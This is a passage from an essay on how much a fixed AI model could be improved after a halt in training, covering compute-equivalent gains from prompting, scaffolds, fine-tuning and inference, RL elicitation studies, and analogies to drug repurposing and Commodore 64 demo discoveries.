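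The arithmetic gains hold up much better. On MultiArith, changing the request for the final answer made little difference, and accuracy still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%. The gains also didn't depend on one exact phrase. With six of the sixteen phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried, the model got more than 70% of the answers right. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing.

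The two biases distort different things, so they don't simply cancel out. Because models had short lifetimes, the record probably contains fewer late finds than people would have made with more time. It also understates the work behind each find, because failures went unreported, and weak starting scores exaggerate the value of some finds. After a halt, people might therefore go on finding things in a fixed model for many years, but with more effort and less gain per find than the famous cases suggest.

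## How much better can a fixed model be made?

On particular tests, cheap techniques have improved existing models as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have, and occasionally more. If developers multiply their training computation by five every year, a gain of that size equals one or two years of growth in computation. But the gains are often narrow, and the little evidence available suggests that combining techniques yields less than the sum of their separate gains. Some of the largest gains also need fine-tuning, which a weight freeze would rule out. People disagree about how much more a fixed model could be improved, and the measurements only partly settle the question.

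### Measuring improvements in training computation

It is hard to compare ten extra points on a maths test with ten extra points on a translation test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got around this by asking how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

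1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation *C* and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same *C*, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training computation a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The third step is the difficult one, because few people would train a huge model just to get one number. Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, looked for published results in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound.

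The estimate for step-by-step prompting is based on two sizes of Google's PaLM model, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about nine times as much computation (540/62 ≈ 9). On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, step-by-step prompting improved the smaller model's results by more than switching to the larger model did. The prompting gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation by a factor of about nine or more.

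Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The table gives some of the estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
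| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| A calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
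| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on general science tests, over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Under a weight freeze, people could use only the first three techniques as described here, and every answer would need extra computation. That may not matter to a mathematician with one hard problem, but an archive with 200,000 pages of registers could hardly afford eighty times the computation on each page. Under a new-model halt, the archive could pay once for fine-tuning and then run the model at the usual cost.

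### Why the large numbers are unreliable

The figure for step-by-step prompting is probably too high. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than it should have been for the computation used to train it, which made it easier to match. Davidson and colleagues got much lower numbers when they repeated the estimate with newer models.

A very large gain can also mean that extra pretraining does little for the task. Bigger models that have only been pretrained are not much better at doing what a user asks, because they have learned to continue text. Almost any fine-tuning on instructions will therefore look equivalent to an enormous training run. The figure of 3,900 comes from human ratings of the model's answers, and the fine-tuning was designed to improve those ratings. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a line to scores on a maths test and got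 a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with a majority vote over many answers. They thought such figures were implausible and attributed them to the fitted line.

Some of the most useful techniques have no *C′* to estimate. A bare language model cannot run a program or open a web page, however long it trains, so no amount of training would match a scaffold that lets it do so. Selection also biases the estimates, since researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well.

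The gain may also differ in a larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares methods of training, treats the gain as a function of computation, *f*(*C*), because some improvements help more at larger scales. A single multiplier therefore describes the gain only at the scale where it was measured. Step-by-step prompting did little for models much smaller than GPT-3, so researchers who tested only small models would have concluded that it was of little use. A 20-fold gain measured on a model from 2022 might be 5-fold or 50-fold on one from 2026.

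### Converting a gain into years

If training computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, a gain of *G* equals ln *G* / ln *g* years of growth. With fivefold annual growth, a gain of 20 equals ln 20 / ln 5, or about 1.9 years, and a gain of 5 equals one year.

The number applies only to the test that produced it. The model with a calculator and a search engine was nearly two years ahead on arithmetic but not ahead on translation, even though it also had a translation system. A larger training run would usually have improved both.

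The conversion also leaves out improvements in training methods. If better methods each year triple what a given amount of computation achieves, effective computation grows fifteenfold a year, and a 20-fold gain equals only 1.1 years of progress.

These figures measure how many years of training a technique could replace, not how long people would take to find it. Players of AI Dungeon got step-by-step arithmetic working within about a month, while a scaffold with the same gain might take a team three years to build. So even a reliable figure would not confirm or refute Mollick's ten years.

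### What happens when people combine techniques

If gains multiplied, ten techniques that each gave a fivefold gain would together give a gain of almost ten million, equal to ten years of growth at fivefold a year. Davidson and colleagues suspected the true figure would be far lower, but found few studies that reported results for techniques both separately and together.

One of the systems they reviewed, a program-writing model called AlphaCode, illustrates the problem. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a version with a billion parameters. The share of programming problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. A version with 300 million parameters and all six techniques scored 7.5%, just above the larger model with none. The larger model had taken about six times as much computation to train, so the six techniques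 together were worth a little over a sixfold increase in training computation, far less than six fivefold gains multiplied together. Some of the techniques were small refinements, so this isn't a fair test of the biggest ideas.

*Thomson* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, using its developers' own figures. The developers gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, further post-training. They also tested a method called Fusion, which uses about four times as much computation per answer, on the model with and without that post-training.

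| Average score | One pass | With Fusion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B as released | 65.1 | 71.2 | 6.1 |
| After further post-training | 71.9 | 73.9 | 2.0 |

Post-training alone added 6.8 points and Fusion alone added 6.1. If the two had been independent, the combination would have added 12.9, but it added 8.8. Part of the shortfall could be that a better model has fewer mistakes left to correct. That doesn't explain all of it, because Fusion removed 17% of the lost points without post-training and only 7% of those that remained after it. The two methods were probably fixing some of the same mistakes.

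However, fine-tuning can't replace everything a scaffold does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models without a scaffold to match a model that had one. Models of the same size still performed worse than the one they imitated. The gap narrowed or closed when the imitator was larger or could write out more reasoning, or when the scaffold was simpler.

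The researchers also give a mathematical reason. A model that writes only a short piece of reasoning can take only a limited number of sequential steps, but a scaffold that runs a search can keep adding steps. Their argument assumes that some problems, such as finding whether a route connects two points in a large network, cannot be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps. Most computer scientists believe this, but it is unproven. If it is true, people could still gain something from scaffolds during a halt on new models, even after fine-tuning a model as well as they could.

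### Inference, systems and assets

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model, and divide them into three kinds.

An *inference gain* comes from using more computation on each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

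A *systems gain* comes from what people build around the model, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Simple tools make less difference as models improve, according to Goemans and colleagues, but complicated systems may make more, because a better model can do more with them.

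An *asset gain* comes from combining the model with something its developer never had, such as classified data, specialised equipment or rare expertise. A county archive's unpublished card index of local families would be a modest example of such an asset.

All three kinds would still be possible under a weight freeze, except where they depend on fine-tuning.

Goemans and colleagues made no new measurements, and their only figure for asset gains is poorly supported. They cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation. Davidson and colleagues found gains that large from data only for following instructions and for certain maths tests. For fine-tuning on the cleaned scientific papers, the fitted line put the gain on one maths test at 1,700 times, but a direct comparison of models showed only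 that it was above 67 times. None of the data was secret or restricted. An asset gain could still be very large, but the thousandfold figure is not evidence that it would be.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests counting each tenfold increase in inference compute as roughly 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Since 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5, using ten times as much compute on each answer would be worth one year of fivefold growth in pretraining compute.

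AlphaCode fits this rule surprisingly well. Its 300-million-parameter version, given a million attempts per problem, beat its nine-billion-parameter version given a thousand. The larger version had taken about a hundred times as much computation to train, so a thousandfold increase in attempts helped at least as much as a hundredfold increase in training computation, which is consistent with the rule's prediction of about 126-fold.

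But AlphaCode could test its programs on examples and discard those that failed. No such test exists for a faded surname in a parish register, so generating a thousand possible readings may not help an archivist find the right one. The essay warns that the benefit depends on the task. Training can also change the exchange rate. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning made later ones respond to it better. Nobody could improve the rate that way under a weight freeze.

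### Has the ceiling risen over time?

If people keep finding better ways to use a given amount of pretraining, the best scores at each level of pretraining should rise over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for such a rise. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Many were different people's versions of the same pretrained base model.

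For each of six tests, researchers drew a curve showing the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation exceed. They then checked the curve against models from the following period. If post-training methods had improved a lot, far more than 2% of the newer models should have scored above it.

That didn't happen on four of the six tests, which covered broad knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning. On these, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The curve kept rising on hard maths problems, and it moved somewhat at first on a test of following exact instructions.

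Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable maths score for a small model, with 13 billion parameters, rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On the broad knowledge test, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

The small models that scored 3% and 94% had different weights, so these figures don't show a fixed model improving. Many of the later models had probably also seen more text, and more maths, in pretraining, which a scale halt would allow but the other two halts would not. A closer comparison comes from models released after the main leaderboard closed in March 2025, some of which used base models already on it. The old curves still held for these models on every test except maths.

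Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the curve on the knowledge test but well below it on maths and instruction following. Post-training seems to improve how a model works through a problem much more than what it knows. An archivist who needs a model to know the surnames of one Welsh valley would probably do better to put a list in the prompt than to rely on the model having learned them in training.

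The method can miss newly discovered abilities because it ignores the top 2% of models. Zhang and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a small version of Llama that scored 83% on a reasoning test, when the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%. They suspect that isolated results like this come from training on the test or something close to it, and note that others usually copy a real improvement. Ignoring outliers is sensible for predicting what an ordinary developer can expect. But the first model to use a powerful new technique would also look like an outlier, and the curve would not move until other people had copied the technique.

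### Did training add the ability or bring it out?

The value of fine-tuning after a halt depends partly on whether it can give a model new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. If it can only make them more reliable, the abilities a model gained in pretraining limit how much fine-tuning can improve it, and people would eventually approach that limit.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved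 about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts.

A model that solves a problem only once in fifty attempts looks incapable on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. Reinforcement learning can make that rare success routine, but it may also stop the model from using unusual approaches that occasionally solved other problems.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers did enable it to solve problems it could not solve before. But after a halt in training, the best model would have no stronger model to learn from.

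Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe the limit mathematically. They use "elicitation" for making a behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it in practice, and "creation" for bringing a new behaviour within reach. Many kinds of reinforcement learning reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

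Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and *β* is 0.1. The formula then multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. A model that was right 1% of the time before training will be right 99.5% of the time afterwards. But if it was right only once in a billion attempts, it will still be right only about once in 45,000, so it will seem no more capable than before.

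In practice the second model would improve even less than that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns from the model's own attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can overcome this limit.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the model could do beforehand. If the model already reaches full solutions occasionally, training makes them more frequent. If it lacks a necessary skill, someone has to teach it that skill first. A third possibility is that the model has every skill separately but can't combine them. For example, it might be able to read an old script and to expand Latin abbreviations, but fail on a page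 that requires both.

Qu tested the last case on artificial tasks with three small language models. Models that had mastered each part of a task sometimes made no progress under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. They improved substantially after a modest number of worked examples that combined the parts. These results are only weak evidence about large models. But if large models behave the same way, a great deal would be left to do after the training of new models stopped, because a thousand separate skills make almost half a million pairs.

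The clearest case of an ability that was already present is in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, where Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) improved models using labels the models had produced themselves. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, such as "true" or "false" for a list of claims. It then keeps adding and revising labels so that the model can predict each one from the rest and no two contradict each other. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels or put them into the prompt.

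On tests of common misconceptions and mathematical correctness, this worked as well as using the correct labels. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with an estimated 60% for human annotators. No one had given the model any correct answers, so the knowledge must have come from its pretraining. The plain prompts used for comparison often did no better than chance, so part of the improvement may have come from getting the model to understand the task.

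The method fails when nothing would lead the model to the distinction that people want. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance. Similarly, a model could easily follow an archive's own rules for transcribing abbreviations, but only if someone supplied them.

Whether an ability is hidden or missing therefore depends partly on budget. Li and Liu say that what a model can reach depends on how many attempts people allow and how they search. An ability that appears once in a million attempts is out of reach for a county archive, but a government with its own data centre might find it in an afternoon.

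### The dispute over how much is left

Some people who work on AI safety think current models have large untapped abilities. They think most people underestimate these abilities and tend to treat what they don't know about as if it didn't exist. They point out that when GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of what people later got it to do. Companies have since moved on to new models faster than anyone can explore the old ones. They expect that in three years people will know how to do far more with today's models, even if nobody can name an example now.

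The record of GPT-3 and the cheap gains that Davidson and colleagues found both support the first part of this. But developers now build many of those techniques into a model before release. Fusion helps less after post-training, as one would expect if developers had already captured some of the easy gains. So the large overhang in GPT-3 is not good evidence that newer models have an equally large one. The argument about the next three years might still be right, since measurements of known techniques can't rule out a technique that no one has invented.

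Sceptics reply that the gap has probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. They accept that models may be able to do better on messy tasks whose results are hard to judge. They would estimate the limit there by assuming that a model could do about as well as it does on the tasks it was trained for. Some also doubt that better scaffolds would add much. One noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a software repair test with little more than a command line, compared with its best score of 74%.

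Yue and colleagues' results support the idea that reinforcement learning draws out existing ability, but they also found that it left much of that ability unused. With every training method they tried, the trained model's success rate on its first attempt was well below the original model's success rate within 256 attempts. They tested small models and methods from 2025, and developers have had time to improve on both. The sceptics' estimate for messy tasks depends on how well skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to them, which none of these studies measured.

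One sceptic guessed that very heavy spending on inference might be worth six to twelve months of progress. At the exchange rate of 0.7, that gain would take about three to ten times as much inference if progress means fivefold growth in training computation each year, or roughly seven to fifty times as much if better methods raise effective growth to fifteenfold. The guess is reasonable for increases of that size. But the sceptic had in mind spending as much as human wages, or much more. If that meant a hundred times the usual amount, the gain at the same exchange rate would be between 14 months and two years. The guess would then be too low, unless returns fall off at high spending, which is quite possible.

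A stronger claim is that nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do. Suppose someone claimed that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the computation used in pretraining, could get them to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Most experts would probably disagree, but they couldn't prove the claim false, because no one has tried anything like it. Besides extra inference, the team could use new kinds of fine-tuning, new scaffolds and new ways of altering a model's internal activity as it runs.

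No one can prove that a fixed model lacks an ability. Even Yue and colleagues' hundreds of attempts per problem show only what a model does with one kind of prompt. But an ability that no one can rule out may still be very unlikely. For example, no one can prove that GPT-2 couldn't automate AI research, but few people expect it to.

Extending existing trends can give a useful estimate of the limit for some abilities, but not for all. Zhang and colleagues' study is close to a direct test of this method. On four of their six tests, a curve from one period predicted the best results of the next quite well. For maths, the method would have failed badly. Someone using the earliest results would have put the limit for small models near 3%, and could not have told from those results that maths was an exception.

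Estimates of how much a fixed model can be improved would be more useful if they stated the resources and time they assume. Goemans and colleagues say that developers are increasingly asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because its absolute limit is becoming harder to find. People could find out what a team of fifty could do with a model in a year, without changing its weights, by hiring the team. A long halt would allow something much closer to four years of work by thousands of teams, which would cost far more to test.

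## What do inventions that stayed the same show?

No AI model has been in wide use for decades, but many medicines have. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, as a fixed model's weights do after release, and doctors keep finding new uses for it. Drug companies register most new uses within a few years of approval. The rate then falls sharply, but a few very valuable uses were found after forty years or more. Hobbyists who still program a home computer from 1982 have seen a similar pattern, although most of their recent discoveries are small.

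Medicines are the closest historical parallel to a weight freeze, because a drug's molecule is fixed and a chemist who alters it has made a new drug. A doctor can still change the dose, add a second drug or treat a different kind of patient, much as a user can change a prompt or a scaffold.

### Who finds new uses for a drug?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for particular uses, called indications. Doctors may also prescribe it for anything else they think it will help, a practice called off-label use.

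Researchers traced the new uses found for 29 drugs in the five years after the FDA approved them in 1998. They searched a drug database, the medical literature and patents for the first report of each use, then asked the people who wrote the reports whether the idea had been theirs. They found 143 new uses, about five per drug. Practising doctors discovered 82 of these (57%) without help from drug companies or university researchers.

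The true number may be higher. *Market Failure in the Diffusion of Clinician Developed Innovations* (von Hippel and DeMonaco) found that doctors who discover a new use typically put little effort into spreading it, so some uses probably never reached a journal. But a reported use may not work. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that 21% of prescriptions are off-label and that only 27% of those are supported by evidence of safety and effectiveness.

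*Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval. That seems too soon for doctors to have discovered many new uses, so they were probably often carrying over uses they knew from similar drugs. People do the same with a new AI model when they reuse prompts that worked on the last one.

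### How long do new uses take?

The best data on when drugs gain new uses cover approved uses, which are easier to date than off-label ones. *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021) covers 197 drugs that the FDA approved from 1997 onwards and that later faced competition from generics, the cheap copies other companies may sell once a drug's legal protection ends. Only 64 of the drugs (32%) gained another approved use. A drug's chance of gaining one peaked at just over 4% a year, one to two years after its first approval, and was below 1% by year 15.

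The 197 drugs gained 116 indications, or about 0.6 each, over an average of 16 years. Doctors and researchers reported about five uses for each of the 1998 drugs in five years. These were different sets of drugs, but the gap is so wide that approved indications must leave out most of the uses people try. Some of the missing uses would have failed a proper trial, and nobody paid to test others.

Generics explain part of the decline. A company gains little from an expensive trial if its competitors can sell the same drug for the new use, and only 3 of the 116 indications were added after generics appeared. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues estimated what would have happened if generics had always been at least five years away. The yearly chance of a new indication still fell, from nearly 4% to around 1% after 15 years, and the total rose only from 116 to 134. The remaining decline could be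 because the easier uses were found first or because companies turned to newer drugs. We can't tell which from these data, and the record of old AI models has the same limitation.

Even with a 1% chance each year, a drug would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of gaining another indication over another 30 years. This assumes the yearly chance holds steady for that long, which nobody has observed.

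Cancer drugs gain new uses more often. In *Subsequent Indications in Oncology Drugs*, Patterson, Motyka and colleagues (2024) found that 56 of 86 drugs that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2018 had gained at least one more approved use by February 2024.

| Group | Median time to first new indication | Median time to most recent one |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 0.7 years | 7.6 years |
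| Second quarter | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Third quarter | 2.4 years | 4.6 years |
| Slowest quarter | 5.7 years | 6.9 years |
| All 56 drugs | 2.1 years | 5.5 years |

The drugs that gained uses fastest were still gaining them after more than seven years, so gaining uses quickly at first doesn't mean that a drug will stop gaining them early. But half of the 56 drugs had been on the market for less than ten years, too short a time to reveal a use that takes twenty years to find.

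Many of the new approved uses were modest. Of the 56 drugs, 34 gained approval for a new type of cancer, but 28 gained approval for use at a different point, usually earlier, in treating a cancer they were already approved for, and 23 gained approval for use in a different combination, such as with a second drug. Using a drug in a new combination is rather like putting a model into a new scaffold.

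Looking back from the new uses avoids the cut-off. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Supplemental Indication Approvals* covers the 146 new indications that the FDA approved from 2017 to 2019. The original approvals dated from before 2010 in 21% of cases, so those drugs were at least seven years old when they gained the new use. In 38% of cases, the original approvals dated from 2015 or later.

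A drug's later uses can also become more common than its first. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues cite a history of three drug classes, two for stomach acid and one for depression, in which about 75% of use was eventually for something other than the first approved indication. *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines* found documented off-label uses for 292 of 486 drugs (60%) on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. Drugs on that list are unusually valuable, so the share for all drugs may well be lower.

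### Aspirin, thalidomide and sildenafil

Bayer began selling aspirin for pain and fever in 1899. In the 1940s Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out bled more than he expected. He reasoned that a drug that slowed clotting might prevent heart attacks, and began giving aspirin to middle-aged men. He published his first results in 1950 and by 1956 had reported on about 8,000 patients. But he had no untreated group to compare them with, and few doctors paid attention.

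In the late 1960s other researchers showed that aspirin stops platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, from sticking together. A 1988 trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks found that a month of aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease by about 23%. The discovery lag was about 50 years if we count Craven's first paper as the discovery and almost 90 if we count that trial. The lag for GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning also depends on whose discovery we count, but it was either a month or nineteen months.

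Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and its maker withdrew it in 1961 because it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a man with a painful complication of leprosy, hoping only to help him sleep. The man's skin began to clear within days. The FDA approved the drug for this complication in 1998.

The drug's other major use, treating the bone marrow cancer myeloma, came from a theory. In 1994 researchers in Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston showed in rabbits that thalidomide blocks the growth of new blood vessels, which tumours need. The wife of a man with myeloma contacted Folkman, and her husband's doctors in Arkansas agreed to try the drug. It didn't save him, but it helped another patient. In 1999, 42 years after the drug first went on sale, the doctors reported a response in 32% of 84 patients, most of whom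 had already had intensive treatment. Later research found that thalidomide works against myeloma largely by making the cancer cells destroy proteins they depend on, so the theory behind this use was at best incomplete.

Sildenafil, probably the most famous repurposed drug, is a poor example of a late discovery. Pfizer was testing it for angina, a kind of chest pain, in the early 1990s when men in the trials reported erections. When the company began selling the drug in 1998, as Viagra, it was for erectile dysfunction. The equivalent in AI would be a developer noticing an ability while testing a model before release. A better example is sildenafil's second use, against high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which the FDA approved in 2005. Researchers inferred this use from the fact that the enzyme sildenafil blocks is also active in the lungs.

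### Chance, reasoning and screening

The first clue came by chance for aspirin, the leprosy complication and Viagra. Reasoning about how the drug worked led to the myeloma and lung uses. Five famous examples can't show which route yields more, and the routes often overlap. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* concludes that discoveries by pure chance are relatively rare in pharmacology, and that most begin with a lucky observation that researchers then follow up deliberately. Craven's patients bled by chance, but other doctors changed their practice only after there was an explanation and a large trial.

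Reasoning can also lead to a new use for an old invention decades later, when a new problem arises. Dexamethasone, a steroid that calms inflammation, went on sale in the late 1950s. In 2020 a trial showed that it cut deaths by about a third among Covid-19 patients on ventilators. Nobody could have found that use in 1960, and some uses of today's AI models will also go undiscovered until somebody needs them. Reasoning often fails, too. Doctors had plausible grounds for giving Covid-19 patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, but it didn't help them.

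Systematic screening means checking many drugs against many diseases, either in the laboratory or in existing records. Jung and colleagues trained a program to look for signs of off-label use in doctors' notes. It covered about 2.4 million pairs of drugs and conditions (1,602 drugs and 1,472 conditions), and the researchers used independent data to confirm 403 of the uses it predicted, or about one pair in 5,900. Doctors had already tried all 403 uses, and the program didn't test whether the drugs worked. This method couldn't find effects that nobody has noticed, because no notes would mention them.

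Nobody seems to have counted what each of the three routes found for the same set of drugs. The closest figure is the 57% of new uses for those 29 drugs that came from practising doctors. The doctors may have reasoned their way to some, but few had the means to run a large screen. For those drugs, at least, people who noticed things at work found more new uses than organised research did.

### A home computer from 1982

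Commodore sold the Commodore 64 from 1982 until the company went bankrupt in 1994. Hobbyists still write "demos" for it, short programs that show off pictures and music, often for competitions. Several versions of its chips exist, but the demos run on the original hardware, so a new effect has to come from a new way of using it. Unlike most old AI models, the Commodore 64 still has some people exploring it, so it can show what people find in a third or fourth decade.

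The most striking late find was a better way to play recordings on the computer's sound chip. The chip has three voices that can each play a few simple wave shapes, but it has no proper way to play a recording. Programmers got around this by changing the volume setting very quickly, but that setting has only 16 levels, so recordings sounded rough. In 2008 a Finnish programmer known as SounDemoN found a way to get 256 levels.

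He explained how in an article that a forum user copied into the thread *Combined waveforms with noise / uses for waveform fragments*. He had assumed that a voice with every wave shape switched off would fall silent, and his first version needed two voices. Then he found that the voice holds its last voltage for a few seconds. A program can therefore let the wave run unheard until it reaches the right level, switch it on for an instant to set the voltage, and switch it off again. In *Platform Hopping*, the Swedish programmer Linus Åkesson shows how to repeat this about 7,800 times a second, fast enough to reproduce a recorded sound. The method uses one of the three voices and a lot of the processor's time.

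Remix64's *New revolutionary C64 music routine unveiled* (2008) announced a Commodore 64 music routine that played four recorded sounds at once. The computer's sound chip had been able to do this for 26 years, including 14 after production ended. Engineers had designed the chip's circuits deliberately and still hadn't listed this ability. Nobody designs a language model's abilities one by one, so models probably have at least as many left to discover.

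SounDemoN knew of almost no emulators (programs that imitate the machine on a newer computer) that could play his routine properly. The people who wrote them had copied the behaviour they knew about. Unlike an exact copy of the weights, a small AI model trained to imitate a larger one may have the same weakness, since it learns from answers to questions that somebody thought to ask.

The later graphics tricks mostly recombine older ones. A sprite is a small picture that the graphics chip can move around the screen. Åkesson's *Massively Interleaved Sprite Crunch* (2016) describes a trick, now called sprite crunch, that corrupts the chip's record of which row of a sprite it is drawing. A programmer called Pernod first used it in 1989, and another, Crossbow, explored and described it in more detail in 1997. In 2016 Åkesson used it to make columns of letters stretch and shrink independently.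 He says the chip's quirks had long been known, but nobody had used them in that way.

In 2009 the group Crest developed a picture format for the Commodore 64 that, according to C64-Wiki's *NUFLI*, allows three colours in each block of 8 by 2 dots, while the standard mode allows two in each block of 8 by 8. Earlier formats with more colours flickered, but this one didn't. People still make tools for such pictures. In July 2025 Commodore News (2025) listed NUFLIX Studio, which converts ordinary images for the machine.

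The graphics chip can show only eight sprites on one line, but in *Nine Explained* (2025) Åkesson describes a demo that seems to show nine. It does this by drawing one of the nine as background at the right moments and by using a trick that programmers had used since 1992.

The sound routine was a large find by the machine's own standards, and the 2009 format was an improvement anyone could see. The finds of 2016 and 2025 are clever, but only an expert can see how much is new. The biggest steps in graphics probably came early. C64-Wiki's *Timetable of C64 demos*, an incomplete list, dates the first sprites in the screen border to 1985 and the first pictures in FLI, a method for showing more colours, to 1989. None of the late finds gave the computer a new use outside the hobby. The Commodore 64 is also exceptional, because few machines of its age have kept so many devoted programmers.

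### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug trials are slow and expensive. A company has to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results, which must take up much of the 2.1 years before a cancer drug's first new indication. A user can try a prompt in seconds and often see at once whether it worked, so discovery lags should be much shorter for AI models than for drugs, especially for the first uses people find. Being able to test quickly makes less difference where results are hard to judge. An archive might need months to check an index of surnames against the original registers, and a hospital would still want a trial before it let a model read scans by itself.

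The loss of patent protection has the opposite effect. It stops companies from testing old drugs, so uses they might have confirmed in year 20 are never recorded, and the average recorded lag is shorter than it would otherwise be. An AI company can keep earning money from new uses of an old model as long as it sells access, and anyone who has a model's weights can test it cheaply. People will therefore probably keep finding uses for a fixed model later in its life than we would expect from the drug data.

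Drugs also show effects that nobody was looking for. Sheskin only wanted his patient to sleep, but the drug also acted on the man's skin. A language model mostly does what users ask, so nobody will learn that it can read an old German script until somebody shows it a page. There are exceptions, such as the letter in which Llama 3.3 unexpectedly named a former mayor of Half Moon Bay. But an ability unlike anything people usually ask for could stay hidden much longer in a model than a comparable effect in a widely used drug.

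Language models also have a wider range of possible uses than drugs. Jung and colleagues had 1,472 conditions to consider, while a language model could be tried on a million tasks or more. So many people use these models that they should find the common uses within days or weeks, faster than doctors do with drugs. Finding rare uses could take longer than any lag in the drug registers, because each one needs someone who knows the job and thinks of trying the model on it.

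## What do inventions that kept improving show?

In most of the famous cases of inventions that took decades to have their full effect, somebody thought of the main use early. Most of the delay came from improving the invention, inventing other things it depended on, and rebuilding workplaces around it. This weakens the comparison with steam power, electricity and lasers that people often make when they expect a long search for new uses. During a weight freeze, people could still build tools for a model and reorganise their work, but a use that needed a better model would have to wait.

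Steam and electricity are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) adopts a definition in which such a technology has a lot of room for improvement at first and eventually spreads widely, has many uses and works well with many other technologies. A model whose weights nobody may change has lost much of that room. So for each later use of steam or electricity, we need to ask whether the original invention could have served it.

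### Steam

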